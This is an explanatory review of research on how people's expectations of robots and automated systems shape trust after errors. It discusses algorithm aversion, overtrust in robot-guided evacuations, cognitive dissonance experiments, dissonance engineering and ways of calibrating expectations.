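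Participants next spent time alone with Nao, which a hidden experimenter controlled. Nao guessed which of 32 famous figures they were thinking of and exchanged personal details with them, such as hobbies and favourite films. It conversed fairly naturally with some participants, but with others it made grammatical mistakes, misunderstood several answers and sometimes could handle only "yes" or "no". The table gives three of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

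| | High skill | Low skill | Expected assistant | Expected competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.03 | 3.38 | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Sociability | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 3.27 |
| The interaction | 4.23 | 3.61 | 4.08 | 3.77 |

Nao's skill mattered more than its expected role. Ratings of the interaction differed by about 0.84 standard deviations between high and low skill, compared with 0.39 between assistant and competitor. People who expected a competitor found Nao significantly less sociable but not significantly less competent. Horstmann and Krämer had predicted that a skilled competitor would seem more threatening than a clumsy one, but people preferred the skilled robot whichever role they had read about.

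They also measured participants' experience with robots, including contact with real robots, reports and science fiction. People with more experience had more negative expectations of robots in general, such as that robots would try to free themselves from humans. Neither experience nor negative expectations significantly predicted how people rated Nao. This suggests that meeting a robot can outweigh ideas people picked up from films, although the study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect.

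By contrast, negative attitudes were still associated with lower trust after people met the housekeeping robot TIAGo, perhaps because it gave them much less to judge than Nao, which held a conversation with people.

Everyone in the experiment had read that Nao was highly skilled, so the results do not show that expectations about skill are unimportant. The clumsy version probably disappointed people, but someone with no expectations would also give poor ratings to a robot that kept misunderstanding them. A direct test would be to tell some participants beforehand that Nao was limited. If they rated the clumsy robot higher than participants who expected a skilled one did, the difference would be due to the expectation. The description was also about Nao's future roles, while the misunderstandings happened during the interaction itself.

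Appearance may affect how strongly people react to a robot's mistakes. *Robot attractiveness and human emotional barriers* reports experiments on service robots that make errors. In public settings, very humanlike robots provoked more disgust than less humanlike ones and made employees less willing to accept them. The study attributes this to the robots' failure to meet high expectations. Eeriness is another possible explanation, since very humanlike robots can disturb people who have seen no error.

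### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

The "perfect automation schema" is the belief that machines, unlike people, rarely make mistakes. Someone who holds it will trust a new machine readily, then withdraw that trust after seeing an error. There is some logic in this, because a calculator that gets a sum wrong is probably broken, while a tired colleague who makes the same mistake may well get the next one right.

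*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of university students using automated decision aids. Students with little experience of an aid considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted, so it did not necessarily make them better calibrated to the aid's reliability.

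The schema combines the belief that automation performs very well with the belief that it works either perfectly or not at all. *Trust in the Danger Zone* showed that these beliefs are only weakly related, so a person could expect excellent performance and still tolerate an occasional mistake.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research has contradicted the schema. To investigate the conflict, they gave people a simulated medical X-ray task with support and told them the support came from an AI, a human expert or a novice. Separating the expert from the novice is useful because, if people trust a machine more than a novice but less than an expert, a study that compares it with only one of them will give a misleading picture of how people see machines and humans.

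People can also lose a lot of trust after one failure without having expected perfection. Suppose a person's initial expectation, *p*, carries as much weight as *m* trials of experience. After *n* trials with *s* successes, a reasonable new estimate is:

(*m p* + *s*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Two people may both expect a robot to succeed 90% of the time but have different grounds for expecting it. Suppose one is guessing and gives that expectation the weight of a single trial, while the other has better evidence and gives it the weight of ten. After one failure, the first person's estimate falls to 45% and the second person's only to 82%. Participants in experiments have usually only just started using the machine, so a sharp loss of trust may be reasonable given how little other evidence they have.

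### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which more than 2,300 participants chose whether to tie their bonus to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a human. In most of the studies, that human was the participant. The forecasts were about either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model performed, some how the human performed, some both, and some neither.

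The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. The humans' errors were 15–29% larger in forecasts about business students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

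Participants in the first study also estimated how often a forecast would come within five percentiles of a student's true position. The actual figures below come from the bonuses, which paid a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that fell within that range.

| Forecaster | Actual | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen only this forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
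| Model | 18% | 47% | 28% |
| Participants themselves | 14% | 37% | 27% |

People who had seen no forecasts were far from expecting perfection from the model, but they still expected much more than it delivered. People who had seen it perform were therefore partly justified in losing confidence in it, and even they still overestimated it. Their mistake was to turn to a forecaster who was even worse. Their estimates of the model's performance also fell nearly twice as far as their estimates of their own.

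Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a human because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right, and found no support for this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which also suggests that they do not require perfection.

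Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The measure was the weight people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

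The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts were also more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70 on a five-point scale). Confidence in the model fell when people saw it make mistakes. People also seemed more willing to choose the model over another participant than over themselves. An algorithm may therefore have an initial advantage over a stranger, but lose it once people see its errors or when the alternative is their own judgement.

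### Following a robot that has just failed

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which people followed a robot even after watching it make a mistake. The machine, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", led volunteers to a conference room, but for some of them it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once they were inside the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

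Paul Robinette and colleagues report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot during a simulated emergency, though half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Because that half was only 13 people, the result is compatible with up to about 20% of people refusing to follow a robot after seeing it perform badly.

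In smaller tests, the robot failed more seriously. Five people who had seen it break down still followed it, according to Computerworld. When the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two obeyed and two stayed beside the robot. Robinette told Bioscience Technology (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

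The researchers suggest that participants under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. Participants may also have reasoned that the robot could know the fire exits even if it was bad at finding a meeting room. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The experiment clearly shows that people relied on the robot, but it is weaker evidence of how much they trusted it.

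In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, the same group (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) measured both in virtual mazes, offering online participants a robot guide in each of two rounds. In one experiment, participants earned a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. In the other, the screen announced an emergency and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Some robots led directly to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. The table covers participants who chose the robot in the first round.

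| Second round | After good guidance | After failed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used the robot again | 83% | 70% |
| Bonus: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency: used the robot again | 97% | 50% |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90% | 35% |

When only a bonus was at stake, the robot's failure greatly reduced trust, but most people used it again, and the difference in use was not significant. Some were curious, some thought a poor guide was better than none, and some hoped the robot would improve. In the simulated emergency, reliance fell along with trust. The kind of failure made no significant difference in either experiment.

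Differences between the experiments may explain why half of the online participants abandoned the robot in an imaginary emergency, while everyone in the main experiment with smoke followed it. The online participants had seen the robot fail at the same task they were about to repeat. They had also read that some robots were bad guides and that about half of people survived without one, and they could decide calmly before the clock started. The people in the corridor had to decide in front of the robot, with an alarm sounding. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

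### What decides the reaction?

Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020) point out in *Warning* that a mismatch between expectations and a robot's abilities can cause disappointment if people notice the robot's limits, and misplaced trust if they don't. Noticing can take a long time. In pilot tests for the mazes, one robot kept searching everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Robinette and colleagues dropped this kind of failure because participants were so slow to recognise it.

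Whether people stop using a machine they no longer trust depends partly on their alternatives. Participants in the forecasting studies could rely on themselves, and people in the mazes could search alone. If the alternative seems worse, a person may sensibly keep using a machine they distrust. People can also keep relying on a machine that failed at one job if they think the failure is weak evidence of how it will do at another.

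People may be less forgiving when a machine acts without asking. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had 324 people try a simulated smart home that sometimes acted against their wishes. Such a conflict occurs, for example, when the system turns off a light the user has just switched on. Conflicts reduced trust and acceptance more when the home had a higher level of automation. This is consistent with people's greater willingness to use an algorithm they can modify, although participants in this study judged only an on-screen simulation.

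A machine can also work correctly and still fall short. Halvachi and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study of 122 people by Mishler and Chen, in which trust fell after a malfunction and also after the car asked the driver to take over. The designers may have intended such a request, but it will disappoint a driver who thought the car could manage on its own. *From Rights to Rites* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in the home: people may reject a system that functions correctly if it violates norms of restraint, politeness or care. Rating only how well a system functions would miss this kind of disappointment.

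There is less evidence about machines that exceed expectations. Trust in TIAGo rose as it approached people, and Halvachi and colleagues mention a study in which drivers became more accepting of automated driving after trying it. In both cases, people may have been relieved that nothing bad happened, without thinking the machine had performed better than expected.

Komatsu and Yamada suggested that designers could lower expectations to create a positive gap. But in their own results, students who liked the robot less at the start also tended to like it less at the end. Low expectations may also stop people from trying a machine at all, as happened with the army robots that units never unpacked.

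### After the first meeting

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, so they show only first reactions. The formula for updating an expectation suggests that differences in those reactions might fade with longer use. If the two people who expected a 90% success rate used a robot that succeeds 60% of the time, their estimates after 100 trials with 60 successes would be 60% and 63%, even though they reacted differently to the first failure.

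People can correct an opinion of a machine that is too low only if they keep using it. Someone who gives up after the first failure sees no further evidence and may hold that opinion for years. People who expect too much keep using the machine, so they have more chances to discover their mistake. Opinions that are too low may therefore last longer than opinions that are too high, provided that the machine's errors are easy to see. When errors are rare or hidden, continued use can lead to complacency instead.

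The little evidence on repeated contact is moderately encouraging. In one study, people talked with a social robot twice. Their expectations changed, and the second conversation was a better experience overall, despite severe problems with the dialogue. Employees who have met a social robot at work have also grown to like it more.

People may come to expect more over time. *From novelty to necessity* (2025) analysed what customers wrote about technology in hotels and similar businesses, including service robots. Customers moved from using the technology for its novelty to using it out of necessity, and they increasingly expected emotional intelligence. A robot that pleasantly surprises guests one year could therefore disappoint them later without performing any worse. Because it relied on what customers chose to write, the study does not show how any one person's expectations changed.

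Researchers who try to follow the same people for longer run into practical problems. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) describes an attempt to study a robot barista in everyday use and offers lessons for long-term research when a study breaks down.

Chatbots are even harder to study over time because developers keep replacing the models behind them. A person who stopped using a chatbot in 2023 after it invented a reference may have been right about that model but wrong about later ones, and would have to try one to find out.

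## Is the reaction to a mismatch cognitive dissonance?

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance is about people like someone who still defends a robot after a bad year, and who may be protecting an earlier decision. If someone stops using the robot after one bad week, they may simply have learned that it doesn't work.

### Festinger's theory

Festinger proposed that people try to reduce the discomfort they feel when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict. The strength of the dissonance depends on how much conflicts with a belief or decision and how much supports it:

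dissonance = D ÷ (D + C)

D is the combined importance of everything that conflicts with the belief or decision, and C is the combined importance of everything that supports it.

Suppose Marta persuaded her family to buy a companion robot for her father by promising that it would talk with him, but it misunderstands most of what he says. If that failure has a weight of 6 and the robot's pill reminders and low price together have a weight of 4, the ratio of the failure's weight to the total is 0.6.

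Marta can excuse the machine by telling herself that her father mumbles and that an update is coming. If those excuses have a weight of 2, the ratio falls to 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. She can instead play down the task. If she decides that her father never liked conversation much, the weight of the failure might fall from 6 to 2 and the ratio, without the excuses, to 0.33. She can also revise her belief and admit that the robot was a bad buy, which ends that conflict but may start another with her view of herself as a sensible person. Or she can put the robot in a cupboard. She is then no longer using a machine that she knows does not work, but the conflict over having bought it remains.

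The weights are made up, and realistic ones are hard to determine. The formula does show why a person's stake matters. A nurse who finds the same robot on her ward has no decision to defend, so its failure need not cause her any dissonance. Marta's response also affects the calibration of her trust. Excusing the robot leaves her trusting it too much, and putting it away could be disuse if the pill reminders were useful.

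Some of the best evidence for dissonance theory comes from results that ordinary learning would not predict. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1965 study in which Philip Zimbardo and others asked people to eat grasshoppers. People were more likely to say they had enjoyed them if the experimenter was rude than if he was friendly. Those with a rude experimenter couldn't explain eating the grasshoppers as a favour to a pleasant person, but they could make sense of it by deciding that the grasshoppers weren't so bad.

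Even this result has a rival explanation. Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people may infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they infer other people's. A person who has eaten a grasshopper for somebody unpleasant might conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that they must not mind eating grasshoppers.

### Surprise and learning without discomfort

Research on expectancy violation, which began with studies of conversations between people, offers a simpler account of disappointment. Unexpected behaviour attracts attention, and people then judge whether it is better or worse than they expected. The adaptation gap is an idea of this kind. The surprise need not be unpleasant. *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015) notes that unpredictable behaviour makes people feel engaged as well as apprehensive, whereas predictable behaviour seems reliable but boring.

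A violation may also affect only one kind of trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately violated people's trust. Their moral trust in it fell significantly, but their trust in its performance did not. Technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, so the experiment could have missed a fall in performance trust. Still, a person can think a robot is competent but insincere without contradiction, so they could react this way without dissonance.

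Learning alone, without dissonance, can explain why trust changes with a robot's errors. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) compares people's trust in a robot before and after a session, grouped by the number of errors it made. After two errors or fewer, scores clustered near the top of the scale. After three or four, they largely overlapped with the scores from before the session, and after five or more, they shifted downwards. People who treat each error as evidence about the robot will produce this pattern whether or not the errors make them uncomfortable.

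Researchers could test whether people feel dissonance when a robot fails or are only learning from the failure. Some participants would choose between two equally attractive robots and recommend their choice to somebody else, while others would be given one at random. Every robot would then fail in the same way. If people are only learning, both groups should lose about the same amount of trust. If they feel dissonance, those who chose should make more excuses for the robot, and some might even come to value it more. The robots would have to look equally good beforehand because people with strong evidence for their choice could reasonably change their minds more slowly, even without dissonance.

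Pleasant surprises can also test whether the reaction is dissonance. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that a robot will be useless, then finds that it is excellent. If all that matters is whether the robot beat his expectations, he should be pleased. Festinger's theory implies that he should also feel some discomfort, because the robot's success conflicts with what he said.

Researchers also need to measure the discomfort, once just after the mismatch and again after the person has had a chance to deal with it. If the reaction is dissonance, the discomfort should rise and then fall, and the people who felt it most should be the ones who changed their beliefs or made excuses.

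### An emergency exercise with a robot

The main attempt to measure dissonance after contact with a robot is *Cognitive Dissonance as a Measure of Reactions to Human-Robot Interaction* (Levin, Adams and colleagues, 2011), a study from Vanderbilt University. In it, 34 people took part in a simulated disaster. Each played an uninjured but contaminated victim who helped with triage (sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment). The room was dim, with a soundtrack of sirens, explosions and screaming, and contained six medical mannequins, some of which breathed or spoke.

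Fifteen participants worked with a wheeled robot that led them from one casualty to the next and asked questions in a synthetic voice. It drove itself along a planned route, but a hidden evaluator controlled its scripted speech. The other 19 participants received the same instructions by walkie-talkie from a person outside the room. Everyone assessed the casualties, then checked the five survivors again.

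Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. According to these statements, they had:

- felt uncomfortable answering the questions
- worried that their answers were inconsistent with each other
- wanted to change some answers
- given answers that conflicted with their earlier beliefs
- always been certain of their answers (reverse scored)
- never had difficulty putting together the facts in the experiment (reverse scored).

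The average dissonance score was 3.90 with the robot and 3.12 with the human (p = .022). The difference is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4 points. Even the robot group's average was just below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people in that group did not agree that they had felt dissonance.

Participants also predicted how a person, a robot and a computer would behave. In one scenario, an agent reaches for a toy duck and ignores a toy truck, and then the toys swap places. A participant who expects the agent to reach for the duck again is assuming that it wanted the duck, while one who expects it to reach for the same place is assuming that it was only repeating a movement. In the robot group, people with higher dissonance scores made fewer humanlike predictions about computers (r = −.57). This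 correlation was not significant in the human group (r = .14), and neither group showed a significant correlation for predictions about robots or people.

These figures come from the researchers' 2011 draft. The journal version is *Cognitive dissonance as a measure of reactions to human-robot interaction* (Levin, Harriott and colleagues, 2013). *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the link with beliefs about computers in the same way but does not repeat the figures.

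### What caused the higher scores?

People constantly test their ideas about other people in everyday life, but they seldom get to test their ideas about robots, which come partly from news and fiction. Levin and colleagues therefore expected contact with a real robot to contradict some of those ideas and cause dissonance.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment tested only its last step. The researchers did not ask participants which films they had seen or what they expected of the robot. People who rated themselves as more experienced with robots tended to report less dissonance, which fits the argument, but the link was not statistically significant (p = .083).

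The toy duck predictions also provide little evidence that participants started out thinking of robots as they appear in films. Participants in the human group had not worked with the robot, so their answers are a rough guide to what people believed beforehand. They made far more humanlike predictions for a person than for a robot. Across both groups, predictions for robots and computers did not differ significantly. However, the questionnaire showed a picture of the plain wheeled robot from the exercise, so it might not have revealed beliefs about robots that look like C-3PO.

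The higher dissonance scores do not seem to come from disappointment with the robot, although that is the most obvious explanation. People trusted the robot less than the human partner, found its instructions less clear and thought it understood them less well. But among people with the same kind of partner, ratings of trust and clarity had almost no connection with dissonance (β = −.01), and the difference in dissonance between the groups was just as large after adjusting for these ratings. With only 34 people, the study could have missed a real connection.

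A heavier workload is unlikely to have caused the reaction. *Human Performance Modeling for Human-Robot Peer-Based Teams* (2009), a page about the wider project, reports that working with the robot generally involved a lower workload than working with the human.

A bigger problem is that the researchers tested everyone in the human group before anyone in the robot group, instead of assigning people at random. Anything that changed in between, such as the kind of people who volunteered or how the staff ran the exercise, could have affected the scores. The difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, education and experience, but this adjustment cannot correct for factors nobody recorded.

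The statements are also a problem. Five of the six concern people's answers to questions, and none mentions the robot. Someone who had just discovered that they knew less about robots than they thought might well feel uncertain about predicting what a robot would do with a toy duck, and would get a high dissonance score just for having learned something.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups. With 15 people, an r of −.57 is compatible with a true value from about −.08 to −.84. The researchers tested correlations for three kinds of agent in each of two groups. If there were no real links and the six tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. The result also concerned computers, although people had just worked with a robot. The researchers suggest that "computer" is a broad category, so people can pick whichever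 memories of computers suit their new view, whereas they had just seen exactly what this robot could do. That could be right, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

### The same statements in other experiments

Levin and colleagues thought the link with computers was not a fluke because they had found one in another study, but that link was in the opposite direction.

*Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency* (Levin, Steger and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments. In the first, 37 students watched a video about a robot. Some heard about OSCAR, who was curious and had "his own goals and interests", and others about V5, which processed data from its cameras. Average dissonance was almost the same for both descriptions. In the OSCAR group, students with higher dissonance tended to predict *more* humanlike behavior from computers (r = .64).

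In the second experiment, which involved no robot, half of 36 students wrote about how human and computer intelligence compare and how living things differ from non-living ones. Their dissonance averaged 0.68 points higher than that of the students who wrote nothing, which is nearly as large as the 0.78-point difference between the robot and human groups in the emergency exercise. Higher dissonance was again correlated with a more humanlike view of computers (r = .58).

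The researchers explain the conflicting directions by saying that working with a robot reveals its limits, while only watching one lets people imagine goals behind its movements. This fits the first experiment better than the second, in which there was nothing to watch. If dissonance can make a machine seem either more or less humanlike, researchers need to predict which will happen before they collect data.

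Baker and colleagues measured dissonance in two online experiments, using data from 2016. They expected people with higher dissonance to attribute more of a mind to a robot if nothing exposed its limits. After writing a short argument, participants watched a 34-second video in which a woman who has lost her keys finds a small robot holding them. In both experiments, people with higher dissonance did attribute more of a mind to the robot, although the link was modest (β = 0.29 in the first).

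The second experiment measured dissonance three times. Dissonance just after the writing task predicted what people later thought about the robot, so thinking about the robot cannot have caused that dissonance. People's general sense of conflict over the previous days and weeks did not predict their views of the robot. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because people who tend to agree with negative statements also tend to attribute minds to things.

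But the researchers did not manage to control how much dissonance participants felt. They expected arguing against the existence of God to cause more dissonance than arguing for it, but it did not. Participants who were more religious reported more dissonance after writing about God, and this did not depend significantly on which side they had argued. On Festinger's theory, a believer who has just given reasons to believe in God should have no conflict to resolve. The results are therefore correlational and do not establish that dissonance makes people see minds in machines.

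The table brings together the average scores from all these experiments.

| Situation | Average dissonance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Emergency exercise with a remote human | 3.12 |
| Emergency exercise with a robot | 3.90 |
| Video and pictures of OSCAR, the "curious" robot | 4.07 |
| Video and pictures of V5, the "programmed" robot | 4.15 |
| No robot and no writing task | 2.86 |
| No robot, after writing about minds and living things | 3.54 |
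| Short online video of a robot, first experiment | 2.02 |
| Short online video of a robot, second experiment | 2.92 |
| Life in general over the past days and weeks | 4.12 |

The studies used different participants and slightly different wording, so only large differences in scores matter. People who had worked with a real robot did not score higher than students who had only seen videos and pictures, or than online participants thinking about their everyday lives. The statements may well measure uncertainty or mental conflict, but a high score is not a sign that a robot has contradicted someone's expectations.

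### Dissonance engineering

The French engineer Frédéric Vanderhaegen uses "dissonance" for something much broader than Festinger's discomfort. Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017), in *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human-machine systems?*, define dissonances as conflicts between pieces of knowledge, whether within one person, between groups such as designers and users, or between a person and a machine. Dissonance engineering aims to find such conflicts and decide whether their risks are acceptable.

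*Dissonance Engineering* (Vanderhaegen, 2014) describes a program that searches for contradictions between rules, each made up of a condition and an action. Two rules contradict each other if both apply at once and one requires an action that the other forbids. For example, a driver may know that braking turns off the cruise control, and that one should not brake when the car is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). If the car aquaplanes with the cruise control on, the driver has a reason to brake and a reason not to. Meanwhile, the water slows the car, so the cruise control may accelerate to get back to its set speed, which is also dangerous.

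Ten people who used cruise control agreed that both contradictions were real. Another of the program's warnings was that drivers might start using the cruise control's "+" and "−" buttons in place of the pedals. Eight of the ten saw no problem with this, but the other two thought it was dangerous because a driver whose feet were away from the pedals would be slower to brake in an emergency.

A driver could have known both rules about braking for years without noticing that they conflict. The dissonance in Vanderhaegen's sense would have existed all that time, but dissonance in Festinger's sense would have begun only when the driver became aware of the conflict and it mattered to them. The grounding of the Royal Majesty involved a similar conflict, between the assumptions of the makers of its GPS receiver and its autopilot. Dissonance engineering might have found that conflict before the ship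 sailed, but a questionnaire about discomfort would not have, because nobody was uncomfortable.

The two meanings sometimes overlap. Vanderhaegen and Carsten also write that dissonance produces discomfort, and they adapt Festinger's ways of reducing it, using the example of a worker who reaches into a running printing press. A worker told that this is dangerous may reply that nobody has proved it, admit the danger but claim to like taking risks, put the chance of an accident at one in a billion, or stop reaching in, which is the only response that makes the worker safer.

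They also suggest that dissonance can improve safety, citing a British trial in which people drove for four months with a speed limiter that they could override. On a scale where lower scores mean a stronger intention to obey the limit, the average fell from −0.90 before the trial to −1.14 at the end, and to −1.28 after the limiter was off. Drivers may have changed their attitudes to match how they had been driving, but they may also have learned that keeping to the limit added little time to their trips, which would require no dissonance. A comparison like the one with the rude and friendly experimenters could help distinguish these explanations. If drivers who could easily override the limiter changed their attitudes more than drivers who could not override it, dissonance would be the better explanation.

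Later work in this tradition has extended the word "dissonance" further. *Repeatable effects of synchronizing perceptual tasks with heartbeat on perception-driven situation awareness* uses "perceptual dissonances" for differences between what people look at and what they perceive, which most of them do not notice. *Weak Signal-Oriented Investigation of Ethical Dissonance Applied to Unsuccessful Mobility Experiences* adds "ethical dissonance". These categories may be useful to engineers, but evidence about them does not support Festinger's theory.

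### Physiological measures, chatbots and trust

With a physical measure of dissonance, researchers would not have to ask people about their discomfort. According to *Sample records for cognitive dissonance*, Marco Colosio and colleagues recorded people's brain activity in a 2017 study of choices between similarly attractive options, a standard way of producing dissonance. The choices did not involve machines that fell short of expectations. *Synchronization of stimuli with heart rate* connects dissonance with physiological signs of pain, stress and boredom, but such signs have many causes. If a person's heart raced during an exercise with sirens and screaming, researchers could infer little about whether a robot had contradicted that person's beliefs.

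Research on chatbots and other AI has mostly looked at different conflicts. Baker and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which WooJin Kim and Yuhosua Ryoo used chatbots to make people aware of their own hypocrisy about social distancing. Humanlike chatbots were better at producing dissonance and changing behaviour, but the dissonance was about people's own conduct, not about the chatbot. *Behavioral Plasticity in Advanced Technology Adoption* (2024) examines conflicts between what consumers believe about AI products and what they do, using pairs of statements expressing opposing values. Someone who objects to a product on principle and buys it anyway may feel dissonance even if it works as expected.

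*Cognitive dissonance affecting information ergonomics in AI supported situational awareness context* argues, without testing the claim, that people who do not trust an AI system are at high risk of dissonance, and will double-check its output and overload themselves. On Festinger's theory, however, a person who distrusts a system and checks it is acting consistently. The conflict arises when someone distrusts the system but relies on it anyway, perhaps because a manager insists.

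Dissonance might also explain why people keep obeying a faulty robot. Someone who has already followed it into the wrong room can either admit that this was foolish or decide that the robot must know what it is doing. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, designed a field study around this explanation and a rival one, selective attention, in which people don't notice the robot's faults. Participants in a university library followed a delivery robot that led them to a private room that might be off-limits, and later stopped in front of an emergency exit. Obedience alone cannot show which explanation is right, because people might also obey out of politeness or because they assume the researchers have made sure it is safe. To support the dissonance explanation, the researchers would have to show that people obeyed more after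 freely choosing to follow the robot than after being told to, or that their discomfort fell once they had found an excuse for obeying.

None of these studies examines fiction, dissonance and trust together. The Vanderbilt exercise measured dissonance and trust but not exposure to fiction. Horstmann and Krämer measured people's experience, including fiction, and their ratings of a robot after meeting it, but not dissonance. Baker and colleagues describe the relationship between dissonance and judgements such as trustworthiness as "still underexplored". Huber's *Cognitive Conflict When Interacting with Robots* proposes a study of whether conflict depends on how much of a task people hand over to a robot, but that study would not cover fiction either.

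A study could examine trust, expectations from fiction and dissonance together by randomly giving some participants a story about a gifted robot and others an unrelated story. Half of each group would then choose a robot and recommend it to someone, while the rest would be assigned one at random. Every robot would then fail at something the robot in the story could do. If the story increased discomfort mainly among people who had chosen their robot, and the most uncomfortable of them then made excuses for it, Festinger's theory would explain the reaction well. If readers of the robot story simply lost more trust, whether or not they had chosen their robot, then the story had raised their expectations and the failure had corrected them.

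## How can expectations be brought into line with what a machine does?

Designers and employers can try to correct people's expectations before they use a machine, while they use it or after it has failed. They could also wait for machines to improve. Malle and colleagues warn that this would mean years of misplaced trust and disappointment, and that people who have given up on robots may not come back. Newer machines also have limits that users must learn.

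### Plain design

The German designer Dieter Rams called a design honest if it does not make a product seem "more innovative, powerful or valuable than it really is". Matsumoto and colleagues proposed a similar principle for robots, minimal design, which holds that a robot should have few humanlike features so that people neither overestimate nor underestimate it. A companion robot called Maah, for example, looks like a piece of furniture. A robot without expressive eyes gives people less reason to think it understands them.

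Malle and colleagues add that makers should introduce new abilities in small steps. The Roomba vacuum cleaner first signalled errors with beeps and later with recorded announcements, and it moved from random wandering to simple mapping. Owners had to revise only a small part of their mental model with each change. The robot Pepper, by contrast, launched with a humanlike body and advertised emotions all at once. Malle and colleagues would have started with a robot that only followed people's gaze, and added a humanoid body once the gaze-following helped it recognise people and take turns in conversation. They would have advertised emotions only after the robot had something equivalent to them.

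The contrast between the two robots illustrates the idea but does not test it. A Roomba has one job, and its owner can see the result, so people would probably have understood it quickly however its makers developed it. A plain body may also do little to lower expectations. In Komatsu and Yamada's coin game, students expected about as much from a beeping Lego robot as from a robot dog, though an experiment with only 20 students could have missed a difference.

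Adding automation in small steps can also fail when one of those steps causes a large change in people's behaviour. Car makers have added automation gradually, but Malle and colleagues warn that at some point a small improvement may lead drivers to act like passengers, even though the car still needs them to watch the road.

Designers can also set expectations too low. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people will then assume the robot is useless. They distinguish expectations of a robot's work from expectations of its social skills. A designer might therefore want a delivery robot to look capable of carrying things but not of chatting.

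### Modest introductions

It is easier to change what people hear about a robot than to change its body. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) introduced 24 people to a robot pet, either AIBO or a toy dinosaur called Pleo, in a way that set high or low expectations. The introductions changed what people first believed the robot could do. People with low expectations were less disappointed, and Paepcke and Takayama report that they also rated the robot as more competent. This contradicts theories of self-fulfilling prophecy and confirmation bias, which predict that people who expect more will also see more.

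Because the researchers set the expectations, regression to the mean cannot explain this result, although it might explain the one in the coin game. But with 12 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The competence ratings also show that satisfaction and accuracy are separate goals. Both groups met the same kinds of robot, so if their ratings differed, at least one group misjudged what it saw.

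Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested introductions on a larger scale and measured accuracy. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 skin lesions that an AI system had assessed for melanoma. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for the assessment's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the assessment. They earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the AI's predictions.

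The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. The fifth also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Only this disclosure made a reliable difference to calibration, and only when people judged individual cases. It made no reliable difference to their trust in the system as a whole.

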